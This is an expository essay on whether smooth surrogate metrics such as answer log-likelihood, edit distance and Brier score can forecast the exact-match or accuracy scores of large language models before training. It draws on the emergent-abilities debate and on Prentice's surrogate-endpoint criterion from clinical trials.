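# Smooth surrogate metrics for AI capabilities, and why they are harder to choose before training than after

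## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build these models in a range of sizes, and they want to know what a large one will be able to do before they pay to train it. Small models are a good guide to how well a large model will predict text in general, but a much poorer guide to its particular abilities. This is because the usual score gives credit only for a fully correct answer, and small models often earn none.

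A smooth surrogate metric is one proposed way around this. The original metric is the score people care about for a task, such as the share of sums a model gets exactly right. A surrogate metric is another measurement of the same model that a forecaster uses to predict the original metric. It is smooth if it changes gradually as models grow, so that a simple curve fits it. Choosing the right surrogate before training the large model is harder than finding one afterward, when researchers can nearly always identify one that would have predicted the model's results.

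### One task and two scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported how well the model could add two random numbers when asked in words. The natural score for this task is exact match, which gives credit only for the right number. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how this score changed with model size on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters reached 8%, and the one with 175 billion reached 80%. Extending the trend from the versions below 6 billion would have given a flat line near zero.

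The task has changed since then, but the scoring rule is the same. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) applied exact match to frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. Most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

The other way to score the same sum is to measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer, regardless of which answer it would output. Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), some models have single tokens for numbers like "147", while others use one token per digit. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number of seven to nine digits into three tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its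 vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm of that product is the answer log-likelihood. It is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and it becomes more negative as the probability of that answer falls.

Suppose three models of increasing size are asked to add 123 and 456. They give the correct answer, 579, probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.4, and it is the likeliest answer only for the largest model. If each model prints its likeliest answer, the original metric, exact match, is 0, 0 and 1. The surrogate, the natural log-likelihood of the correct answer, is −6.9, −3.0 and −0.9. The probability of the correct answer rises fiftyfold from the first model to the second, which increases the surrogate but leaves exact match at 0.

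Real models show something similar. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported that the score of the correct answer improved smoothly as models grew, both for arithmetic and for simple questions about who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the correct names no significant probability. Larger models gave George Washington most of the probability for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. So the score can improve smoothly while models pass through stages that a user would regard as very different.

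### Loss, compute and scaling curves

Cross-entropy loss comes from the same probabilities. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it),

the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. Training works by pushing this number down over an enormous body of text. Researchers also compute it on the correct answers to a single task, where it is the answer log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over tokens. The two uses are easy to confuse. Loss on general text describes the model as a whole, and loss on a task's answers describes the model on that task.

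The other axis of most graphs in this field is training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

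A scaling curve plots a score against compute or model size, usually with a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that each equal step to the right multiplies the scale by the same factor. For loss on general text, Ganguli and colleagues describe a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. They compare predicting individual abilities to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting seasonal averages. Any one task covers a small part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves.

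Many tests are multiple-choice and need a slightly different score. The tester counts the option with the highest probability as the model's choice, and multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model scores 1 if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, but 0 if it is all on one of them.

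### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave a name to jumps like the one in three-digit addition. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. Several other definitions exist, but Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find that this one is the most used in the academic literature. They also describe a continuing dispute over whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring rule.

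The threshold for a task varies between models. On one arithmetic test that mixes addition, subtraction and multiplication, Wei and colleagues place the jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and at 10²³ for LaMDA, a Google model. They also list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later PaLM model beat chance, although GPT-3 and LaMDA had stayed near chance at more than twice that size. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. The old figures for arithmetic are now out of date. The four openly available models that *Modular Arithmetic* tested, three of them with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition.

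A flat curve can also mislead people about its cause. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense a word has in a sentence. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model at a comparable size. Then PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, clearly passed the test at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute. The developers could not have known from the flat part of the curve that more scale would be enough.

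The most important part of the 2022 paper for the question of surrogates is an analysis in its appendix. Wei and colleagues took six tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, all from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. In three of them the model had to write an answer, for example by unscrambling a word, and in the other three it had to pick one. For each task they plotted cross-entropy loss on the answers next to the ordinary score. They stated beforehand that, where the score was at chance, a flat loss would mean the small models were not improving at the task at all, while a falling loss would mean they were improving in a way the score did not register.

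The loss fell with scale on all six tasks. Even among small models whose answers were no better than guesses, the larger ones gave the correct answers more probability. This is good evidence that an all-or-nothing score can hide progress. Yet Wei and colleagues wrote that the analysis did not let them predict the scale at which the score would jump.

The jump would have been hard to predict from the small models' loss for two reasons. First, on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the same scale as the jump, where the loss started to improve at a different rate. A line fitted to the small models alone would have missed it. Second, every small model scored near chance, whatever its loss, so even with perfectly straight loss curves, no one could have told from these models how low the loss had to go before scores would start to rise. On the multiple-choice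 tasks, accuracy rose around the scale where the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to separate, and that separation depends on the wrong options as well as the right one.

### The question as Wei put it in 2023

The following year, Jason Wei, the paper's first author, wrote a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, in which he answered critics who had shown that some jumps disappear under a score with partial credit. He thought exact match was still just as important. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any rule for rewarding closeness would be arbitrary and would not help the person who asked.

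Wei did grant that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it let people predict the score they care about. He posed a testable question: whether one can use the accuracy and cross-entropy loss of a set of small models to predict a large model's loss, and then map that loss to the large model's exact-match score. At the time, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. He wrote that a steadily improving surrogate might lead one to expect an ability to arrive eventually, but that nobody had studied well enough how accurately one could predict when. He noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

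### Three demands on a surrogate

Wei's question involves a two-stage forecast. The forecaster first fits a curve s = f(C) to small models, where s is the surrogate and C is training compute, and reads off s at the planned model's compute. The link function, y = g(s), then turns that value into a prediction of the original metric, y. A direct forecast instead fits y to C.

A useful surrogate must therefore be one that people can extrapolate, which means the curve that fits the small models must still hold at the scale of the large one. Smoothness helps but doesn't guarantee this, as the kinks in the 2022 loss curves show. Wei's post singles out a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

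The surrogate must also determine the original metric through a stable link function, meaning that a given value of s goes with the same value of y in the models used for fitting and in the model to be predicted. Loss on general text is the standard example of a measure that extrapolates well but can fail this requirement. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on web text and compared this ranking with the models' ranking on six hard reasoning tests. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. These were finished models with different designs and training, which is a harder case than one family growing in size, but it is the case a developer faces when choosing among candidates. The question with four options and a probability of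 0.4 on the correct one shows the same problem on a small scale, because one value of the surrogate goes with two different scores.

Finally, the forecaster must choose the surrogate before seeing the result it is supposed to predict. This is a requirement on the procedure, so no property of the metric can satisfy it. The 2022 analysis could not have met it, because Wei and colleagues picked their six tasks for having already shown a jump. The computer scientist Tianshi Li raised a related complaint about the work that explains jumps by the choice of metric. She pointed out that it does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

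### Who needs the forecast

Developers need forecasts of a model's abilities to decide what to train. Patel and colleagues describe model development as a series of comparisons between architectures, bodies of training text or training recipes, which teams would like to settle before committing the full budget. Often they only need to know which option will score higher. If recipe A will beat recipe B at full size, a forecast that gets both scores wrong by the same amount in the same direction still leads to the right choice. When developers are deciding whether to build a very large model at all, the predicted scores themselves also matter, because the expected abilities have to be weighed against the cost.

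People who watch for dangerous abilities need to know whether the next model will succeed at a task that earlier models fail. A correct ranking of models that all fail is of little use to them. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear at scale without existing in smaller models, and that they may be difficult to anticipate. Schaeffer and colleagues say that governments and economists also have an interest in predicting abilities, since regulation and taxation may depend on what future systems can do.

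Surrogate metrics are most needed where evidence is scarcest. Patel and colleagues observe that tests at the frontier can require human experts or costly experiments, and that small models may all have indistinguishable scores on hard reasoning tasks. A forecaster can easily measure a surrogate on those models, but cannot learn from them how it translates into success.

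## How a change of metric turns a jump into a smooth curve, and when it does not

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), the critics Wei was answering, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps can appear without any sudden change in the models. In their account, accuracy per token can improve steadily across a family of models while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply, because exact match depends very steeply on accuracy per token. If they are right, scoring the same answers with a metric that depends on it less steeply should make the jump disappear. It does for many tasks, but there are exceptions.

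### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the loss. Let ℓ be a model's average loss per token on the correct answers to a task, and let N be its number of parameters. Suppose the loss falls as a power law:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have lower loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. All they need is for the loss to fall smoothly. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, the model produces that token with probability

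p = exp(−ℓ(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1.

An answer of L tokens is an exact match only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, regardless of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L.

Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. When the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, so on average

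edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

Doubling the length of the answer doubles the edit distance, but it squares the exact-match score. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Loss per token (ℓ) | Exact match (p^10) | Edit distance (10(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
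| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

In the first four rows, the loss slightly more than halves from each row to the next. Under a power law, each step therefore multiplies model size by about the same factor, so the four models would be almost evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis. Over those three steps, the edit distance halves each time, while exact match climbs from under 1% to 60%. A model one step smaller than the first would have a p of about 0.34, an edit distance of 6.6, and an exact match of about 0.002%. A researcher who had tested only the two smallest of these five models would see no apparent progress in exact match but clear progress in edit distance.

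In this calculation, even exact match is a smooth function of p, and its logarithm, −Lℓ, follows the same power law as the loss. The apparent break is also partly due to the size of the test. A 100-question test cannot measure an accuracy between 0 and 1%. At p = 0.6, a model would get 0.6 questions out of 100 right on average, and more than half the time it would get none. Besides the metric, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to having too few test questions to measure the small models and too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve.

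Multiple-choice accuracy works differently, because it is a step function on each question. If the probability of the correct option on a two-option question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, accuracy goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

### What the independence assumption costs

The formula p^L is an approximation because it gives every token of every answer the same probability p of being correct, whatever came before it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that the error rate is not constant, but they defend the formula because its curves look like the published ones.

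The assumption that errors are independent matters a lot when converting between edit distance and exact-match score. Suppose three models write ten-digit answers, one digit per token, and each gets one digit in ten wrong on average. The first makes its errors independently and has an exact-match score of 0.349. The second gets nine answers in ten right and every digit of the tenth wrong, so it scores 0.9. The third makes exactly one mistake in every answer and scores 0. All three have a per-digit accuracy p of 0.9 and an average edit distance of 1. Real arithmetic errors are unlikely to be independent, since a missed carry can make neighboring digits wrong too.

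The formula also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If a model writes a three-digit answer as a single token, then L = 1 and exact match equals p, so answer length cannot make the curve steeper. If the score still jumps, p itself must have risen quickly.

The calculation shows how a smooth improvement could look like a jump. Whether this explains the jumps in real models is an empirical question.

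### Rescoring real models

The developers of BIG-Bench had noticed the pattern a year earlier. They had devised a measure, "breakthroughness", of how abruptly performance rises with scale. According to Berti and colleagues, tasks such as identifying chemical elements and detecting figures of speech scored high on it. But as Wei recounts, the BIG-Bench paper also reported that the log-probability of the correct answers improved smoothly across scales. The paper discussed whether the metric might be partly responsible for the jumps.

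Schaeffer and colleagues turned this suggestion into predictions and tested them first on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 then available through OpenAI's API (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. Edit distance also rose roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula predicts.

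This is good evidence that exact match missed progress on these two tasks. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because many curves would fit the results from four models, the largest two of which differ in size by a factor of 26.

The second test kept exact match as the metric but used more questions, to detect whether small models have a tiny but non-zero chance of answering correctly. Every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer. The flat part of the original curve was therefore partly due to having too few questions to measure very low accuracy. Later researchers addressed this problem by sampling many answers per question.

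Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results for other families of models. To find jumps in BIG-Bench, they calculated a score by dividing the total range of a family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The score is high when most of the improvement comes in a single step. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. They also found that more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

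The 92% is suggestive but not conclusive, because two very popular metrics would collect most of the jumps even if the choice of metric played no part. Comparing metrics within a task gives stronger evidence. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps mostly did not appear under the other scores. Some jumps could also appear by chance, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for a few accidental jumps.

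The third test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. The researchers picked tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This result later drew a serious objection, which is covered in the discussion of chance levels below.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they replaced that error with the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They also produced a jump with handwritten characters by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump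 where the underlying improvement is gradual, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose that way.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* became more careful in its conclusion between versions. An early version called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published at NeurIPS says it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that language models might still have real emergent abilities. The published version also allows that some abilities may appear abruptly because the power law breaks at some scale, while others are products of the metric.

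### Jumps that remain

The calculation above assumes that the loss on a task's answers falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as support, but those laws describe average loss on general text, and the loss on a single task may behave differently.

On some tasks the loss itself bends, so no steep function of p is needed to explain the change. This happens at the kink in the phonetic-alphabet task that Wei singled out and at the elbows that Wei and colleagues found in 2022. Even on the modified-arithmetic task that Wei showed for comparison, he called the loss only "slightly smoother" than the original score.

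Wei's other counterexample came from BIG-Bench tasks scored with several partial-credit metrics. Performance still rose sharply, and at the same threshold as before. This is harder to interpret, because a metric can give partial credit and still be steep. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated two such metrics, ROUGE-L-Sum and BLEU, which score a model's text by the words it shares with reference texts. Under each, the score dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it scores matching runs of up to four words and the answer is too short to contain a run of four. A sharp rise under a partial-credit metric therefore counts against the 2023 explanation only if that metric follows accuracy per token fairly closely.

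### A Brier score no better than guessing

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenization and basic design. Three large runs, at 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the results against pretraining loss, the model's loss on its general training text, instead of model size.

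On this axis, the three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly performed about equally well if their losses were equal. On eight of the 12 tasks, including trivia questions and questions about a given passage, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model stayed near chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then performance began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a large collection of English exam questions; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

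MMLU and RACE, a reading-comprehension test, are both multiple-choice exams scored by accuracy, with worked examples in the prompts. Yet accuracy on RACE rose steadily, while accuracy on MMLU stayed around 25%, the level of guessing among four options, until the loss passed the threshold. The metric alone can't explain this difference. Du and colleagues hypothesize that it arises because MMLU's subject matter is harder.

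They then applied two continuous metrics to MMLU and C-Eval: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. For a question with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them:

Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

Here qⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The result is averaged over questions, and lower is better. Both metrics showed the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but never below 0.75.

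A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75. The correct option contributes 0.75² = 0.5625, and the three wrong ones contribute 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875. A model that also ignores the question but always puts its whole probability on option A scores 0 when A is correct, which is a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If models move from the second behavior to the first as they improve, their Brier score falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the graph shows steady progress even though none of them has learned anything about which answers are right.

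Du and colleagues object to the LaMDA result. They inferred from the low values in the published graphs that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. On that scale, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If the inference is correct, the smooth curves mostly recorded small models becoming less wrong in a way unrelated to the questions. The inference is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis. Du and colleagues also point out that the loss on correct options can fall while the loss on wrong options falls with it, leaving the model no better at choosing between them.

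Their result has limits. They tried continuous metrics only on the two sets of exam questions, so the jump on the word problems, which were scored by exact match, could still come from the metric. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenization, because losses measured on different text or tokens are not directly comparable. Performance also rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the change was more a bend in the curve than a leap.

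Still, even a bend is enough to produce a threshold in model size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training text, pretraining loss falls smoothly as

loss = ℓ∞ + (N₀/N)^a,

where ℓ∞ is the lowest loss that models can approach, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability appears only below a loss of η, it appears only in models with at least

N = N₀ × (η − ℓ∞)^(−1/a)

parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues also begin with a smoothly falling loss, but in their calculation accuracy is above zero at every size and simply too low to notice. In the account of Du and colleagues, models on the wrong side of η have no ability on the task to measure. A larger test would help in the first case and would find nothing in the second.

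### Sudden changes under a smooth loss

More recent evidence comes mostly from watching single models as they train. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

One of the survey's examples is a score that Olsson and colleagues devised in 2022 to measure how much a model benefits from earlier text. The score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. It is continuous because it is a difference between two losses, yet it changed abruptly within a narrow stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models studied, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. The survey also describes work by Chang and colleagues from 2024 that followed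 the loss on a million tokens through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or dropped suddenly, at consistent points across the runs.

The overall loss can fall smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Barez and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that models learn many separate units of ability, each possibly quite suddenly, with common patterns learned before rare ones. The overall loss would then decline gradually because it averages over many small jumps that happen at different times.

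*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output shifted together during training. The experiment used five runs, each with a different random seed. In the same band of training, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words grew and then collapsed while the variety of correct ones kept growing. Two statistical measures of the output, including one of how much counts vary around their average, also changed direction at that point. The loss stayed smooth on both training text and unseen text. Because several measures moved at once, it is less likely that one badly chosen metric was responsible for the shift. But these were very small models learning to spell, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

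*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces a method, POLCA, that splits each example's change in loss into parts belonging to different directions of movement in the model's parameters. It then groups examples whose parts behave alike. Some groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and improved suddenly when measured this way, although the ordinary loss on the same groups was smooth. For some pairs of groups, the loss along a given direction fell for one while it rose for the other. This supports the idea that smooth curves conceal sudden learning. But the jumps became visible only with a new and rather elaborate measurement, so a sceptic could say they depend on the metric too.

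Changes during training differ from changes with scale. A developer who compares finished models of different sizes sees whether each one learned a skill, but not when. Du and colleagues connect the two, since on their curves models with the same loss perform equally well, however they reached it. Some discontinuities remain even under continuous metrics, and Berti and colleagues include among them results that split into two clusters across random seeds. If only some runs at a given size acquire an ability, the average over many runs can rise gradually with scale even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who can afford only one large run can't tell from that smooth average which cluster the run will land in.

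Whether a curve is smooth therefore depends on the task as well as the metric. GPT-3's arithmetic curve changed shape when the metric changed, and RACE and MMLU had different shapes under the same metric. A smooth curve drawn through existing results is also not a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues thought continuous metrics were "probably better for accurate scaling forecasts", but they did not test a forecast. Their smooth curve for GPT-3's arithmetic already included the largest model. A two-stage forecast of that model's exact-match score would have had to use only the smaller models to fit both the edit-distance curve and the link function.

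## What a surrogate must tell us about the original metric

A two-stage forecast works only if models with the same value of the surrogate also have the same score, whatever their size and training. Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades, and the exact definition one of them gave for a valid surrogate carries over fairly well to language models.

### Prentice's criterion

Drug trials can take years to show whether a treatment saves lives, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that responds sooner and can stand in for the true endpoint, the outcome that matters to patients. As Weir and Taylor (2022) recount in *Informed decision‐making*, the biostatistician Ross Prentice wrote in 1989 that he wanted a surrogate to "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". A test of whether the treatment affects the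 surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice's main condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the outcome. Prentice stated the same condition for the rate at which patients reach the endpoint at each moment. He also required that the surrogate S predict the true outcome T, so that P(T | S) differs from P(T), and that a treatment effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the true outcome.

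A marker may be a valid surrogate for one treatment but not for others, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out.

### Better heart rhythms and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to hope they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on 1,498 patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that these patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers included only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so they already knew the treatment improved the surrogate.

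They stopped giving the two drugs early because too many of the treated patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats were correlated with a higher risk of death, but that did not make them a valid surrogate. If the drugs had affected survival only through these beats, fewer beats would have meant fewer deaths. The drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which the trial did not identify. Prentice's condition therefore fails, because two patients with the same rhythm can face different risks if only one is taking the drug.

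Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* why this kind of failure is easy to miss. A measurement can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. Across 12 trials with 11,955 operable breast cancer patients, those with no tumor left after drug treatment relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no tumor left explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. Healthier patients tend to do well on both measures, which produces a correlation even if improving one does nothing for the other.

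### The criterion restated for models

For a language model, the true outcome is the original metric y, and the surrogate is s. The treatment is everything the developer chooses: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, which text it is, and the rest of the recipe. Call all of this x. The surrogate is valid if

P(y | s, x) = P(y | s).

Once the surrogate's value is known, accuracy must not depend further on model size, data or training recipe. A forecaster who only wants the expected score can accept a weaker condition, E[y | s, x] = g(s), where y is accuracy, s is the surrogate, x is the model's size, data and recipe, and g is the link function.

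The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect. Prentice wanted to know whether a treatment has any effect, which is close to asking whether recipe A beats recipe B, but someone forecasting a score also needs the numerical form of g. A clinical trial randomly assigns hundreds of patients to each treatment, while a developer may train only one large model. When a developer changes the recipe, as when a doctor introduces a new drug, the old evidence about the surrogate may no longer apply.

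This last problem also occurs in medicine. Buyse and colleagues describe how doctors used the time before a colorectal tumor grew again as a surrogate for survival. A treatment's effect on the surrogate explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival in ten older trials, but 46% in a later set of 22. They suggest that such relationships may weaken as more treatments become available for patients whose tumors have started to grow again.

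The criterion is necessary for a forecast but not sufficient. The original metric y is a valid surrogate for itself, since knowing y determines y, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can't extrapolate it.

The requirement that a surrogate's value determine the score is also too easy to meet if the models differ in only one way. Suppose a developer trains a family of models with one fixed recipe, varying only compute, and compute exactly determines both the surrogate and the score. If the surrogate always rises with compute, its value identifies the model and therefore the score. Edit distance would pass, and so would the size of the model's file, provided that it also grows with compute. A real test needs models that reach the same surrogate value in different ways, such as a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly.

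*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's main requirement for a surrogate as a very high and probably unrealistic standard for medicine. Later statisticians have therefore measured how good a surrogate is. Weir and Taylor describe one method, which finds the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets researchers conclude the true outcome would improve too. The equivalent for a language model would be the smallest fall in loss that reliably goes with higher accuracy.

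### From log-likelihood to accuracy

With multiple-choice tests, we can see exactly where a surrogate can become less predictive of the original metric. In their 2024 paper on predicting downstream capabilities, Schaeffer and colleagues break the calculation of accuracy into steps and measure how much each step weakens the score's relationship with compute.

The calculation starts with the answer log-likelihood of the correct option on a single question. Exponentiating it gives a probability:

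p_vocab(correct) = exp(log-likelihood of the correct option).

The subscript is there because this probability is relative to everything the model could write with its vocabulary, including text that is not among the options. The tester then ignores all other text and rescales the probabilities so that those of the options add up to 1:

p_options(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σ p_vocab(option i),

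where the sum runs over all the options, right and wrong. Finally, accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The first formula uses only the correct option. From the second formula on, the result also depends on the wrong ones. The question with a probability of 0.4 on the correct option shows what this does. Suppose the options between them have all of the model's probability, so that rescaling changes nothing:

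| | Other options at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | Other options at 0.6, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The options usually have only a small share of the total probability, which makes the rescaling step matter more. Say a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.004 and each of the three wrong options 0.001. The rescaled probability of the correct option is 0.004/0.007, or 0.57, and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.008 instead, the rescaled probability falls to 0.004/0.014, or 0.29, and the model answers incorrectly. A larger model can give the correct option ten times as much probability as a smaller one and still answer incorrectly, if the probability of one wrong option has grown even faster.

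### Where the relationship with compute weakens

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks covering comprehension, reasoning and world knowledge. Two of the families spanned a wide range of sizes. Pythia had eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT had seven, from 111 million to 13 billion. In the other three, compute varied mostly because the researchers compared copies of one or two model sizes saved at different points in training.

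For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that models trained with more compute always scored better. They then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions passed this mark when scored by the log-likelihood of the correct option. Turning log-likelihoods into probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. When the probabilities were rescaled over the answer options, only about 40% of the questions passed. The Brier score did about as well as the rescaled probability, and accuracy did worse. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues' ordering of the metrics held in at least 82% of the comparisons under each of their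 three measures of correlation.

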